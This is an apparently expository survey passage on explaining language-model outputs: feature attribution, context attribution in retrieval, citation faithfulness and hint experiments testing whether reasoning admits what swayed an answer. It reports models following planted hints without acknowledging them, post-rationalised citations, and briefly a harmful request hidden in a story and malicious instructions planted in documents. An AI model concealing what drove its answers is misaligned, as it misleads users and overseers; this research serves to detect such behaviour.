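minimises f(x₀, x), subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

where f counts the edits and g measures how far the new reply differs from the old one in the respect the user cares about. For example, g can measure whether the replies contradict each other. A separate language model fills in each blank, so the edited prompt remains readable.

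The simpler of their two search algorithms tries replacing each word in turn and keeps the edit with the best score. It repeats this with the remaining words until the reply has changed enough. For a prompt of n words this takes up to n(n + 1)/2 calls, or 171 for the customer's 18-word message. The other algorithm has a fixed limit on calls and divides them between new edits and improvements to promising ones. In one of their examples, a Llama model answered a question about right-wing conservatism by calling political trends complex, but contradicted that answer when the question just said "conservatism".

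Such an edit is easy to understand and, apart from random variation, certainly shows how the model responds to that one edited prompt. How much more it reveals depends on whether a smaller edit would also have worked. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that, for tables of data, the closest possible row with a different outcome is always informative, because every closer row must have the original outcome. Real search programs aren't guaranteed to find the closest row. If the search turns up "one day" instead of 20, the insurer still doesn't know how the model treats an absence of two weeks.

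The methods differ a lot in what they require:

| Method | Access to the model | Model calls for d parts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Text output, or preferably probabilities | d + 1 |
| Exact Shapley values | As for leave-one-out | 2ᵈ |
| Sampled Shapley values | As for leave-one-out | As many as the user can afford |
| LIME | As for leave-one-out | Thousands by default |
| Integrated gradients | Parameters | A forward and a backward pass for each step |
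| Search for a small edit | Text output | Up to d(d + 1)/2, or a fixed budget |

### Long replies and long prompts

Most of these methods date from when models chose between a few labels. An assistant today might reply with a paragraph to a prompt of thousands of words. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's open-source toolkit for this situation, which contains the contrastive search described above and two scoring methods, MExGen and Token Highlighter.

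MExGen comes from Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. When the model's probabilities are available, they keep the original reply fixed and measure how probable it would have been after an altered prompt:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

where y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original reply. This covers the whole reply, but it also mixes the decision with the wording. If the assistant repeated "40 days" in its reply, deleting the phrase from the customer's message would make those tokens less likely, even if the answer were still "No". When only text is available, MExGen generates a new reply to each altered prompt and measures its similarity to the original. The user then has to choose a similarity measure, and some measures could easily rate "you are covered" and "you are not covered" as close.

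To limit the number of calls, MExGen scores sentences first and then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. It also uses versions of the standard methods, LIME and SHAP, that need fewer calls. C-LIME makes about ten altered prompts per unit and changes only a few units at once. L-SHAP considers a unit only in combination with its near neighbours, so it would miss an interaction between the first and last sentences of a long message.

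Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested these methods by removing the highest-scoring fifth of the tokens and measuring how much the output changed. C-LIME or L-SHAP did best in all five pairings of a model with a dataset. On question answering, C-LIME scored 61.2 and a standard SHAP program scored 59.4. Leave-one-out, which needs little computation, was never the best but came close on this task with 59.9. The models were older and had between 306 million and 20 billion parameters, so the exact ranking may not hold for current models.

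Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which highlights better explained a summary. More of them chose highlights based on text similarity than highlights based on the model's probabilities. The researchers suggest that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss. But the participants were judging how convincing the highlights looked, which measures plausibility. In the automated tests, the probability-based scores held up best across different ways of measuring the change in output.

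Token Highlighter needs the model's parameters. It computes the gradient of the reply's log-probability with respect to each token's embedding and uses the gradient's length as the score, so one backward pass covers the whole prompt. Since a length is never negative, the score measures how sensitive the reply is to a token but not whether the token made the reply more or less likely. The reply can also be hypothetical. In one of the toolkit's examples, the prompt places a request for harmful advice inside a story about training warriors. Token Highlighter scores the prompt's sentences against the reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this", and the sentence containing the request scores highest.

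### Predicting the scores with another model

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) go further and avoid calling the model when explaining a reply. They first collect many prompts and replies from that model. They then train a network to assign a lower score, called energy, to real prompt-reply pairs than to mismatched ones. A second network learns to pick out the prompt sentences that go best with a given sentence of the reply. Together the networks have 181 million parameters, and they need separate training for each model.

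This is fast and works with text-only access. However, the networks learn correlations. If the assistant normally refuses because of a long absence but refused this customer for another reason, the second network would probably still pick out the sentence about the absence. Rezaee and colleagues describe their approach as observational, not causal. An insurer could use it to screen thousands of replies for odd cases, but before telling a customer that a sentence mattered, the insurer should delete that sentence and rerun the model.

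### When the model reasons before answering

Written reasoning makes it harder to measure which inputs mattered. If the assistant copies "40 days" from the customer's message into its reasoning, the final "No" may depend directly on the copy and only indirectly on the message. A method that scores only direct effects would attribute the answer mostly to the assistant's own text.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, address this for models that take images as well as text. They estimate how much each token contributes directly to each later token, using attention weights and the activations that attention passes on. With these estimates in a table W and a factor γ that weights paths by length, they add up all direct and indirect paths:

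γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The second term covers paths with one intermediate token, the third covers paths with two, and so on. In one example, an answer depended on an officer's cap. The relevant piece of the image ranked 164th of 176 by direct effect and 51st along the single strongest path. With all paths included it ranked 2nd.

Their method also has to compare image scores with text scores. They blank out the image, the text and then both, measure how much the log-probability of the reply drops each time, and divide the total drop between the two with Shapley values. For the image this comes to

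φ_image = ½ (D_image + D_both − D_text)

where each D is a drop. With only two players, exact Shapley values are cheap.

Yuan and colleagues compared their method with seven others, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3-VL. The test restores tokens in order of score and measures how quickly the probability of the reply recovers. On one benchmark, their method scored 0.581 for image and text together, against 0.554 for the best of the others. This comparison somewhat favours their method, because they used the same kind of measurement to balance image against text. But their method also led by 0.600 to 0.563 when ranking only pieces of the image, where the balancing makes no difference.

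### How scores depend on the baseline

Sarpong and Commey give a simple example of how the baseline changes the result. For a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, integrated gradients gives each input ½ if the baseline is (0, 0), but gives them 0 and 1 if the baseline is (1, 0). The baseline also changes the scores for the insurer's message. If the baseline is a message that already mentions the 40 days, the log-odds start at 1, and the remaining change of only 2 is all attributed to the burst pipe. Both sets of scores are valid because "why No?" and "why No, given that they were away?" are different questions.

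Replacing a column with values from other claims can create impossible rows, such as a home that someone insured for three months and left empty for ten. Some versions of SHAP avoid this by using only replacement values that occur together with the rest of the row. When columns are correlated, these versions give different scores from the others, and a column that the model ignores can get credit because it predicts one that the model uses.

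Correlation also makes rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its simulations with two correlated features of equal effect, their ranking flipped close to 50% of the time, about as often as it would by chance. Another mode of the standard SHAP software did no better. If "days empty" and "claim amount" rise together in the insurer's data, a small difference in their scores would be a poor basis for telling anyone which mattered more.

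With text, the main worry is that blanked inputs are unlike the training data, as Madsen and colleagues pointed out. To blank text, MExGen deletes it by default, the contrastive search rewrites it, and Yuan and colleagues replace it with the token that normally pads out short inputs. Deleting a whole sentence from the customer's message seems safest, since people often send messages like "A pipe burst. Are we covered?" A string of padding tokens in the middle of a message is much less natural.

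### Disagreement between methods

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Rezaee and colleagues found similar disagreement on short biographies that Llama-3.1-8B wrote from lists of facts. The top sentence from leave-one-out was among LIME's highest-rated 63% of the time, which is reasonable for two methods based on deletion. The top sentence from a method that follows attention weights through the layers was among leave-one-out's highest-rated 12% of the time.

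*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared three methods on a small sentiment classifier. Integrated gradients gave steady scores, SHAP's scores changed with the choice of background data, and the attention-based method often highlighted punctuation. The comparison is weak evidence about faithfulness because it was informal and relied partly on whether the highlighted words made sense to a person.

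Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods are designed to answer different questions. This fits leave-one-out and Shapley values in the insurer's case, where 4, 2, 0 and 3, 1, 0 both accurately summarize the same eight numbers. I would not extend it to attention weights. The insurer can test whether the answer would change without a sentence by deleting that sentence, and a method that often predicts the result wrongly is a bad method for that question.

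### The impossibility theorems

Suppose two models produce the eight invented values, but one compares the absence with the 30-day limit while the other reacts to any mention of being away. Every deletion from this message has the same effect on both models, so leave-one-out, SHAP and LIME give them identical scores. The scores can't show which model the insurer has.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. Someone has the scores for one input and wants to know how the output would respond if a feature changed a little, for example whether it would rise or fall. For any rule that decides this from the scores alone,

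specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity and sensitivity are the rates at which the rule correctly recognises each of the two behaviours, in the worst case over the models that show it. Guessing at random achieves the same trade-off. The theorem has several conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline.
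- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
- The models under consideration are flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with a simple piecewise linear shape outside it. Ordinary neural networks are.

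SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The reason for the result is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness forces the score to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. In a made-up example, a claim with 40 empty days gets an output of 0.8 and the average is 0.3, so the score is 0.5 whether the curve is rising or falling at 40. A model can combine any score with any behaviour near 40 if its curve bends the right way elsewhere.

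This theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients when the changes to the input are small enough, because gradients describe exactly how the model behaves right around the input. It also doesn't cover simple models such as linear ones, for which the scores can be perfectly reliable.

A worst-case result may not hold for the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks for each dataset and checked the scores against what happened when they varied a feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at finding features the model ignored. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but none of the methods tested did better on images.

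*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies differently, calling the result unsurprising because nobody should expect linear scores to capture a very complex model. The theorem is stronger than this suggests, since its counterexamples need only two linear pieces outside the range in question. But the paper also shows that scores for single features fail on extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed. Grouping helps in the insurer's case too. If A and B form one unit, leave-one-out and Shapley values both give 4 to the pair and 0 to the payment record. However, it is hard to know in advance which parts belong together.

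Günther and colleagues ask what else a person would need to know for the scores to be useful. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other data that the original prediction alone did not. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and no finite number of further explanations helps. It becomes informative if the person knows that the tree's depth is limited. Gradients become informative if they can't change too abruptly from one point to the next. Günther and colleagues restrict these results to tabular data, and they still consider the methods useful for exploring data and finding bugs. An occasional wrong conclusion does little harm in those uses, but it could do more to a customer who wants to contest a refusal.

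The 3 for "We were away for 40 days" is still correct as the average amount by which that sentence raised the log-odds of "No" when the insurer added it to the other parts of the message. But the insurer can't infer from it that 20 days would have been fine, or that the model applied the limit at all.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then querying the model repeatedly. To find out whether the model applies the 30-day limit, the insurer could submit the same message with 5, 20, 29, 31 and 90 days, several times each to allow for random variation. This would take a few dozen calls and require only text output. If the answer switched from "Yes" to "No" between 29 and 31, that would be far better evidence than any score that the model compares the number of days with the limit. It wouldn't show whether the model took the 30 from the policy, the booklet or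 its memory.

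## Testing which sources the answer depended on

If the assistant switches from "Yes" to "No" between 29 and 31 days, the insurer still has to find out where the limit came from. The citation of P2 doesn't prove that the limit came from P2, because a passage can support an answer the model took from somewhere else.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also causally influenced the statement. If a model produces a statement from memory and then finds a passage that seems to match, the citation is post-rationalised. Such a citation can be incorrect. For example, if someone asks for the capital of Germany and one of the passages praises Berlin's nightlife, a model that already knows the answer might cite that passage just because it contains the word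 "Berlin".

### Moving a citation with a few words

A faithful citation and a post-rationalised one can look identical, so Wallat and colleagues tested whether adding irrelevant text to the prompt would change which passage a model cited. It shouldn't if the answer stays the same. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase to which the model had attached a citation, added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, 12% cited the altered passage when it was a random one, and 57% did when it was a relevant passage that the model had previously left uncited.

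Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and added a control without the planted words. In one version of the test, they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, and counted any citation of that passage. The citation rate was 79% to 90% with the planted words and 100% without them, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

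In their main version, Khan and Bhuyan altered relevant but uncited passages, for which the control rate is zero. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker, citing an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

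Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None moved its citations significantly less often than the original model, and one moved them slightly more often on the web pages. This is to be expected, since the reward didn't depend on which passage the agent cited. However, the agents received fixed passages in these tests instead of searching as they had in training.

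These results show that citations can depend on a passage's wording, but they are weaker evidence about where the answers came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times and changed only the citation. Citing the cartoon passage was also partly defensible, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, because the passage did contain the planted words and the model had been told to answer from the passages. To learn what the answer depended on, the insurer has to track changes in the answer rather than in the citation.

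### ContextCite

The most direct approach is to remove passages and see what happens to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, gave this task the name context attribution and proposed a method that works in four steps:

1. Split the supplied text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make a shortened copy of the text by keeping or deleting each source at random, with a 50% chance of each. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
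3. For each copy, compute the probability p that the model would have given its original answer, and convert it to log-odds.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present.

The formula is a weighted sum, and the fit finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w · vᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where yᵢ is the log-odds for copy i and vᵢ is a list with a 1 for each source present and a 0 for each source absent. The weights are the scores. This is close to LIME with equal influence for every altered prompt. The second term penalises large weights and makes many of them exactly zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. It also explains why 32 copies can be enough for a long text. If k of the d sources matter, the number of copies needed grows roughly in proportion to k log d. In an example about the weather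 in Antarctica, the text had 98 sentences, and the fit traced the answer mainly to two of them.

The method can also explain a single statement in a reply by keeping the preceding text fixed and measuring the statement's probability. This can hide the statement's indirect dependence on a source. If a reply says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the preceding sentence, so removing the source for the birth year may have little effect on the age's probability. Similarly, if the insurer's assistant first wrote that the limit was 30 days and then concluded that the customer wasn't covered, the conclusion might appear to depend on no passage.

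Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two models with three sets of questions and news articles. With 32 copies, it matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients or text similarity. The attention scores came close on one model but did poorly on the other. The researchers also hid malicious instructions in documents and got the model to follow them. ContextCite scored the hidden instruction highest more than 95% of the time, although some of these test sets had only about twenty prompts.

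Thirty-two runs take about 32 times the computation of the original answer, but they can happen in parallel, and one set covers every statement in the reply. A bigger obstacle for the insurer is that closed frontier models don't provide the probabilities needed, as Abbas and colleagues point out. For a short answer like "No", the insurer could instead submit each shortened prompt many times and count how often each reply appears. Four passages give only 16 combinations, so the insurer could test them all rather than a sample.

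### Later methods and what the model already knows

Several later methods are alternatives to ContextCite. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation, TracLLM searches long texts for the influential parts, and TokenShapley combines Shapley-style scores for single tokens with a search for similar examples. *MaxShapley* (2025) proposes a way to share credit among overlapping sources. But its scores come from asking a language model how well each source supports each point of the answer, so they don't measure whether the answer depended on that source.

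In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared ContextCite with AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. They further trained three open models on a collection of cybersecurity documents, then asked them questions with six passages each, three from that collection and three that the models had never processed. None of the four methods was best on every measure, but TracLLM was usually best at identifying passages that were both necessary and sufficient for a correct answer.

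The extra training changed the scores considerably. Agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. If the aim is to measure dependence, a passage's score should fall once the model has learned the fact it states, because the model then depends on the passage less. Trinh and colleagues nevertheless count the change against the methods, because the passages were as relevant as before. A low score is hard to interpret, since it could mean that the passage was irrelevant or that the model already knew its contents. When Trinh and colleagues tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training collection, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

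### When two passages state the same fact

P2 and P4 both give the 30-day limit. Suppose the insurer keeps P1 and P3 in the prompt and tries all four combinations of the other two. The log-probabilities of "No" are invented:

| Limit passages in the prompt | Log-probability | Probability | Log-probability predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 and P4 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.575 |
| P4 only | −0.2 | 82% | −0.875 |
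| P2 only | −0.2 | 82% | −0.875 |
| Neither | −3.0 | 5% | −2.325 |

Leave-one-out gives each passage a score of −0.1 − (−0.2) = 0.1, which makes both look unimportant. A least-squares fit over all four combinations gives each passage a much higher score. With every combination present once, the weight for P2 is the average log-probability with P2 minus the average without it:

(−0.1 − 0.2)/2 − (−0.2 − 3.0)/2 = −0.15 + 1.6 = 1.45

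P2 adds 0.1 when P4 is present and 2.8 when P4 is absent. P2's 1.45 is the average of these two values and also its Shapley value. By symmetry, P4 also gets 1.45.

The weight of 1.45 shares the credit sensibly but poorly predicts the effect of removing P2 alone. It implies that the probability of "No" would fall from 90% to about 21%, when it actually falls to 82%. The fit also predicts a log-probability above zero for the full prompt, which would mean a probability of 178%. ContextCite avoids impossible probabilities by using log-odds, but a weighted sum still can't represent that either passage alone is enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the method to have trouble when many sources contain the same information.

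The four measured values are more informative for the insurer than either pair of scores because they show that "No" was likely when at least one of the two passages was present and unlikely when both were removed. With dozens of passages, nobody can test every combination, but the insurer could group passages that state the same fact and remove each group together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also suggest leaving a few random deletions out of the fit and checking how well the formula predicts them. An error as large as 0.675, the error of every prediction in the table, would be a warning that the formula fits poorly.

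Repetition is hard to avoid in retrieval because the search program looks for passages about the same question. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) makes this point about a shortcut for computing Shapley values that assumes the documents are independent. Repetition can also distort tests of attribution methods. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark that finds the right source for each answer by blanking out parts of a page and drops ambiguous cases. The benchmark kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared only once, but only 37% of those whose fact had a copy. A method that does well on such a benchmark may do worse on an insurer's documents, where the policy and the booklet often repeat each other.

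### Changing a fact instead of removing it

If "No" had stayed likely without P2 and P4, this would show that the model could answer from memory, but not that it had ignored the passages when they were there. Value substitution tests whether the model ignores the passages by making them disagree with its memory.

The insurer would change 30 days to 45 days everywhere in P2 and P4, including their titles, so that an absence of 40 days is within the limit, and then submit the customer's question again. If the answer changes to "Yes", it depends on the number in the passages. If it stays "No", the model may be using a limit learned in training, or it may be answering "No" to any long absence without comparing numbers. The insurer could distinguish these two possibilities by also trying an absence of 20 days.

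Changing only P2 would test something different, because the two passages would then contradict each other. The result would show which passage the model follows when they conflict, but the model might have used both when they agreed.

Abbas and colleagues applied value substitution to answers that state a fact, usually a date. They gave six models 800 questions each, with five retrieved passages per question, and edited a value in the passages that also appeared in the answer. One model still said the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 although the edited passages gave 1866, so the researchers counted the claim as coming from memory. Another followed the edited passages and dated the first iPhone to 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the date was false.

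They excluded values that also appeared in the question, since the model could have copied them from there. They also discarded the 19% to 24% of cases in which the new answer contained neither value, which could bias the rates if those cases were unusual. This left 417 to 498 claims per model:

| Model | Claims from memory | Share of memory claims with a citation | Share of passage claims with a citation |
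|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The two smallest models often failed to follow the citation format. Larger Qwen models tended to answer from memory more often, but model family mattered at least as much as size. The Llama model answered from memory nearly twice as often as the Qwen model of about the same size.

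### How the edit affects the rate

The instruction to include titles comes from a mistake by Abbas and colleagues, who at first edited only the text of the passages. A passage might then mention 2029 under the title "2016 Summer Olympics". A model that took 2016 from the title was using the passage, but the test counted its answer as memory. Correcting this lowered the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. An insurer running the test would likewise have to change every wording of the same period, such as "thirty days" or "one month".

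The size of the change also matters:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

When a passage gives an absurd date, a model shows good judgement by rejecting it, but the rejection is little evidence of how the model treats ordinary passages. The small changes therefore seem the best guide to normal use, so 45 days is a better test value for the insurer than 4,500.

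In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the false value but also stated the true one and objected to the source. Abbas and colleagues counted these as answers from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three human judges checked 120 of the model's answers, and their majority label matched the automatic one 83% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the test attributed the answer to the passages and the judges attributed it to memory, usually because the model had objected to the source.

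The prompt also affected the rate. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate was 5.4% with no example answers in the prompt and 12.6% with four. All these rates are therefore specific to a model, a prompt and a kind of edit.

### Looking for answers from memory without an edit

Value substitution needs a fact that someone can change, and the model must generate a new answer for every test. Abbas and colleagues therefore checked whether ten other methods could identify the memory claims. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen memory claim a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen passage claim. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

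| What the method measures | Mean AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| How the prediction of the disputed token changes without the passages | 0.79 |
| The same comparison for the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| How much the passages contribute to the claim's probability | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

The support check used an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another. In the test, the passages contained the false value and contradicted every claim made from memory, so a careful check should have detected the mismatch. The three other entailment models that Abbas and colleagues tried did no better, so the experiment mainly shows that these checkers miss a changed date. Abbas and colleagues explain the failure by saying that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This is a good reason to expect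 such checks to fail in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain a failure on passages that contradict the answer.

ContextCite scored 0.507 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing a passage takes away its support for every possible value at once. The claim's probability may hardly change if another passage or the model's memory can supply the same value.

The most successful methods examine only the disputed token. In an invented example, a model gives "30" a probability of 95% with the retrieved passages. If the probability is 70% without them, the model had evidently already learned the number. If it is 2% without them, the passages must have supplied it. This comparison requires running the model twice but not generating any new text. However, the 0.79 result applies only when someone has already identified the disputed token. When Abbas and colleagues had the method scan all the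 numbers in an answer, its AUROC on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

More fundamentally, the comparison tests whether a model can answer without the passages, not whether it used them. The same Qwen model could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but in 191 of those cases it still followed the edited passage.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compare the model's activations, rather than its output probabilities, with and without the passages. They look for signs that the model encountered a document in training, and they say their method does not certify which source an individual answer used.

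Abbas and colleagues conclude that detection is not yet accurate enough to act on. The main reason is that memory claims are rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector flags 60% of those and 20% of the rest. It flags 48 memory claims along with 184 sound ones, so about four flags in five are wrong. If a missed memory claim is c times as bad as a false flag, flagging is worthwhile only when

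share of flags that are right > 1 / (1 + c)

If a misleading citation is as bad as an unnecessary check, flagging is worthwhile only when at least half the flags are right, and the best result in the study was 45%. Flagging could still be worthwhile for an insurer that considers the citation much worse than the check. For a single disputed refusal, the insurer would do better to run the substitution.

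### How one model decides to cite

If models cite as readily when they answer from memory, something other than their use of a passage must trigger the citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss looked for the trigger inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same structure. Then they copied activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation. More precisely, they compared the logit for an opening bracket with the logit for a full stop:

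score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the bracket's logit minus the full stop's. A score of 0 means the copied activations had no effect, and a score of 1 means they fully restored the tendency to cite.

The question asked for the capital of Uganda, and one document stated that it is Kampala. The question had the same wording in both runs, but copying the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question between runs was enough to restore or break the citation. Evidently the early layers had marked the name as one that also occurred in the document. Many components in the middle layers then contributed. Disrupting a single attention head removed over 60% of the tendency to cite, but no component alone could restore much of it. The later layers combined these signals.

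The activations at the answer were not among the strongest influences, which suggests that whether the model cites a source depends partly on matching names and not on tracking where its answer came from. An assistant that works this way might cite P2 because P2 mentions the same things as the customer, whether or not it had used P2.

When van Dort and Heuss made the components that favour citing 20% stronger, over 90% of missing citations appeared, and the answers hardly changed. Weakening the components that citing depended on removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. These results are good evidence that the components they found control citing. The evidence that citing is separate from answering is less direct, because they did not trace how the model produces the answer. They also studied only one model, mostly with a single document in the prompt. On harder questions with several documents,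 strengthening the components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

### From memory to the training data

If the insurer finds that the "No" came from memory, it may want to know which training documents were responsible. Influence functions estimate how the output would change if training had given one document z slightly more weight:

influence(z) ≈ ∇log p(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

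The gradients show how changes in the parameters would affect the probabilities of the output and of the document, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The estimate holds for small changes near the end of an idealised training process. It doesn't prove what a model trained without z would have answered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a more direct method, datamodels, which fits a formula like ContextCite's to models trained on different subsets of the data, but this would take far too much computation for a large language model.

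Text matching is much faster, averaging 4.5 seconds per reply in *OLMoTrace*. A similar tool in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) finds the longest word-for-word matches, keeps the rarest because common phrases match many documents by chance, and retrieves the documents around them. OLMoTrace also merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted span may not appear in full anywhere in the data. The lack of a match is weak evidence that the text has no source in the data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in longer pieces of code made OLMoTrace miss the true source.

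Madsen and colleagues use similarity search, which can also find documents that express the same idea in other words. But they acknowledge that similarity does not prove causation.

The insurer's case would be difficult for all these methods. Home policies often contain a similar limit on absences, so the model probably learned the pattern from many documents. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, for the same reason that removing P2 changes little while P4 is still in the prompt.

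## Testing the reasons a model gives for its answer

Asking the assistant why it refused would take the insurer less work than these tests, but the reply would be more predicted text, like the "No" itself, and would not necessarily match what happened in the first run. Written reasoning has a similar weakness, since a model may produce it after settling on an answer.

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that such a reply isn't an explanation. The software produces it by just running the model again. A real explanation of the mechanism would draw on the parameters, activations or training data behind the answer. If the model can't access these while it writes, its account can't reflect them. Sarkar calls these accounts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. For example, when New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a court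 case it had invented was real, it replied that the case was real and that legal databases contained it.

This argument's claim about access is doubtful because, while a Transformer writes an explanation, attention takes in activations from earlier positions, including the one where the model predicted "No". Some information about the original computation is therefore available, at least within the same conversation. It is hard to establish whether the model uses that information, but researchers can test the explanation without knowing. They add or remove something that might influence the answer, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the explanation mentions what they added or removed.

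### Hint experiments

In the first tests of this kind, researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switched its answer to B, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the professor.

Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that planted biases changed models' answers without appearing in the models' written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two models that reason before answering. Young (2026), who reviews this work in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

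Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable parameters. In the 10,276 cases where the answer switched to the hinted option, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 70% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. The reasoning acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% of those presented as the model's earlier answer.

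These rates depend heavily on the judge. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. A keyword search, with three other models judging the unclear cases, raised the average from 70% to 83%, and the rate for hints about an expert's opinion from 54% to 97%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's experiment, far above the 39% from 2025. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

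Customers usually see only the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the model was prompted to select an option, which didn't require discussing the hint.

Anthropic has stated in the documentation for several recent models that hint tests no longer work because the models rarely follow hints. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed hints, although less often when the hint was wrong. Every model was more likely to disclose following a wrong hint than a correct one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. This is partly because models sometimes reach the correct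 answer on a second try without using the hint. Excluding the questions where this happened reduced the gap to 19 points.

The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them. But the newest commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out mentions of the hints. Redwood Research also found that an older model, Claude 3 Opus, judged the same transcripts much more harshly than Claude Opus 4.8 did.

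Even with a perfect judge, these experiments would miss cases where a model credits a hint that made no difference to its answer, so a model that mentioned every hint would get a perfect score.

### Four reruns without the remark

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) count both kinds of error in self-attribution, a model's own statement of which supplied information its answer depended on. To find out what the answer really depended on, they remove one piece of information, keep everything else the same, and sample four new answers.

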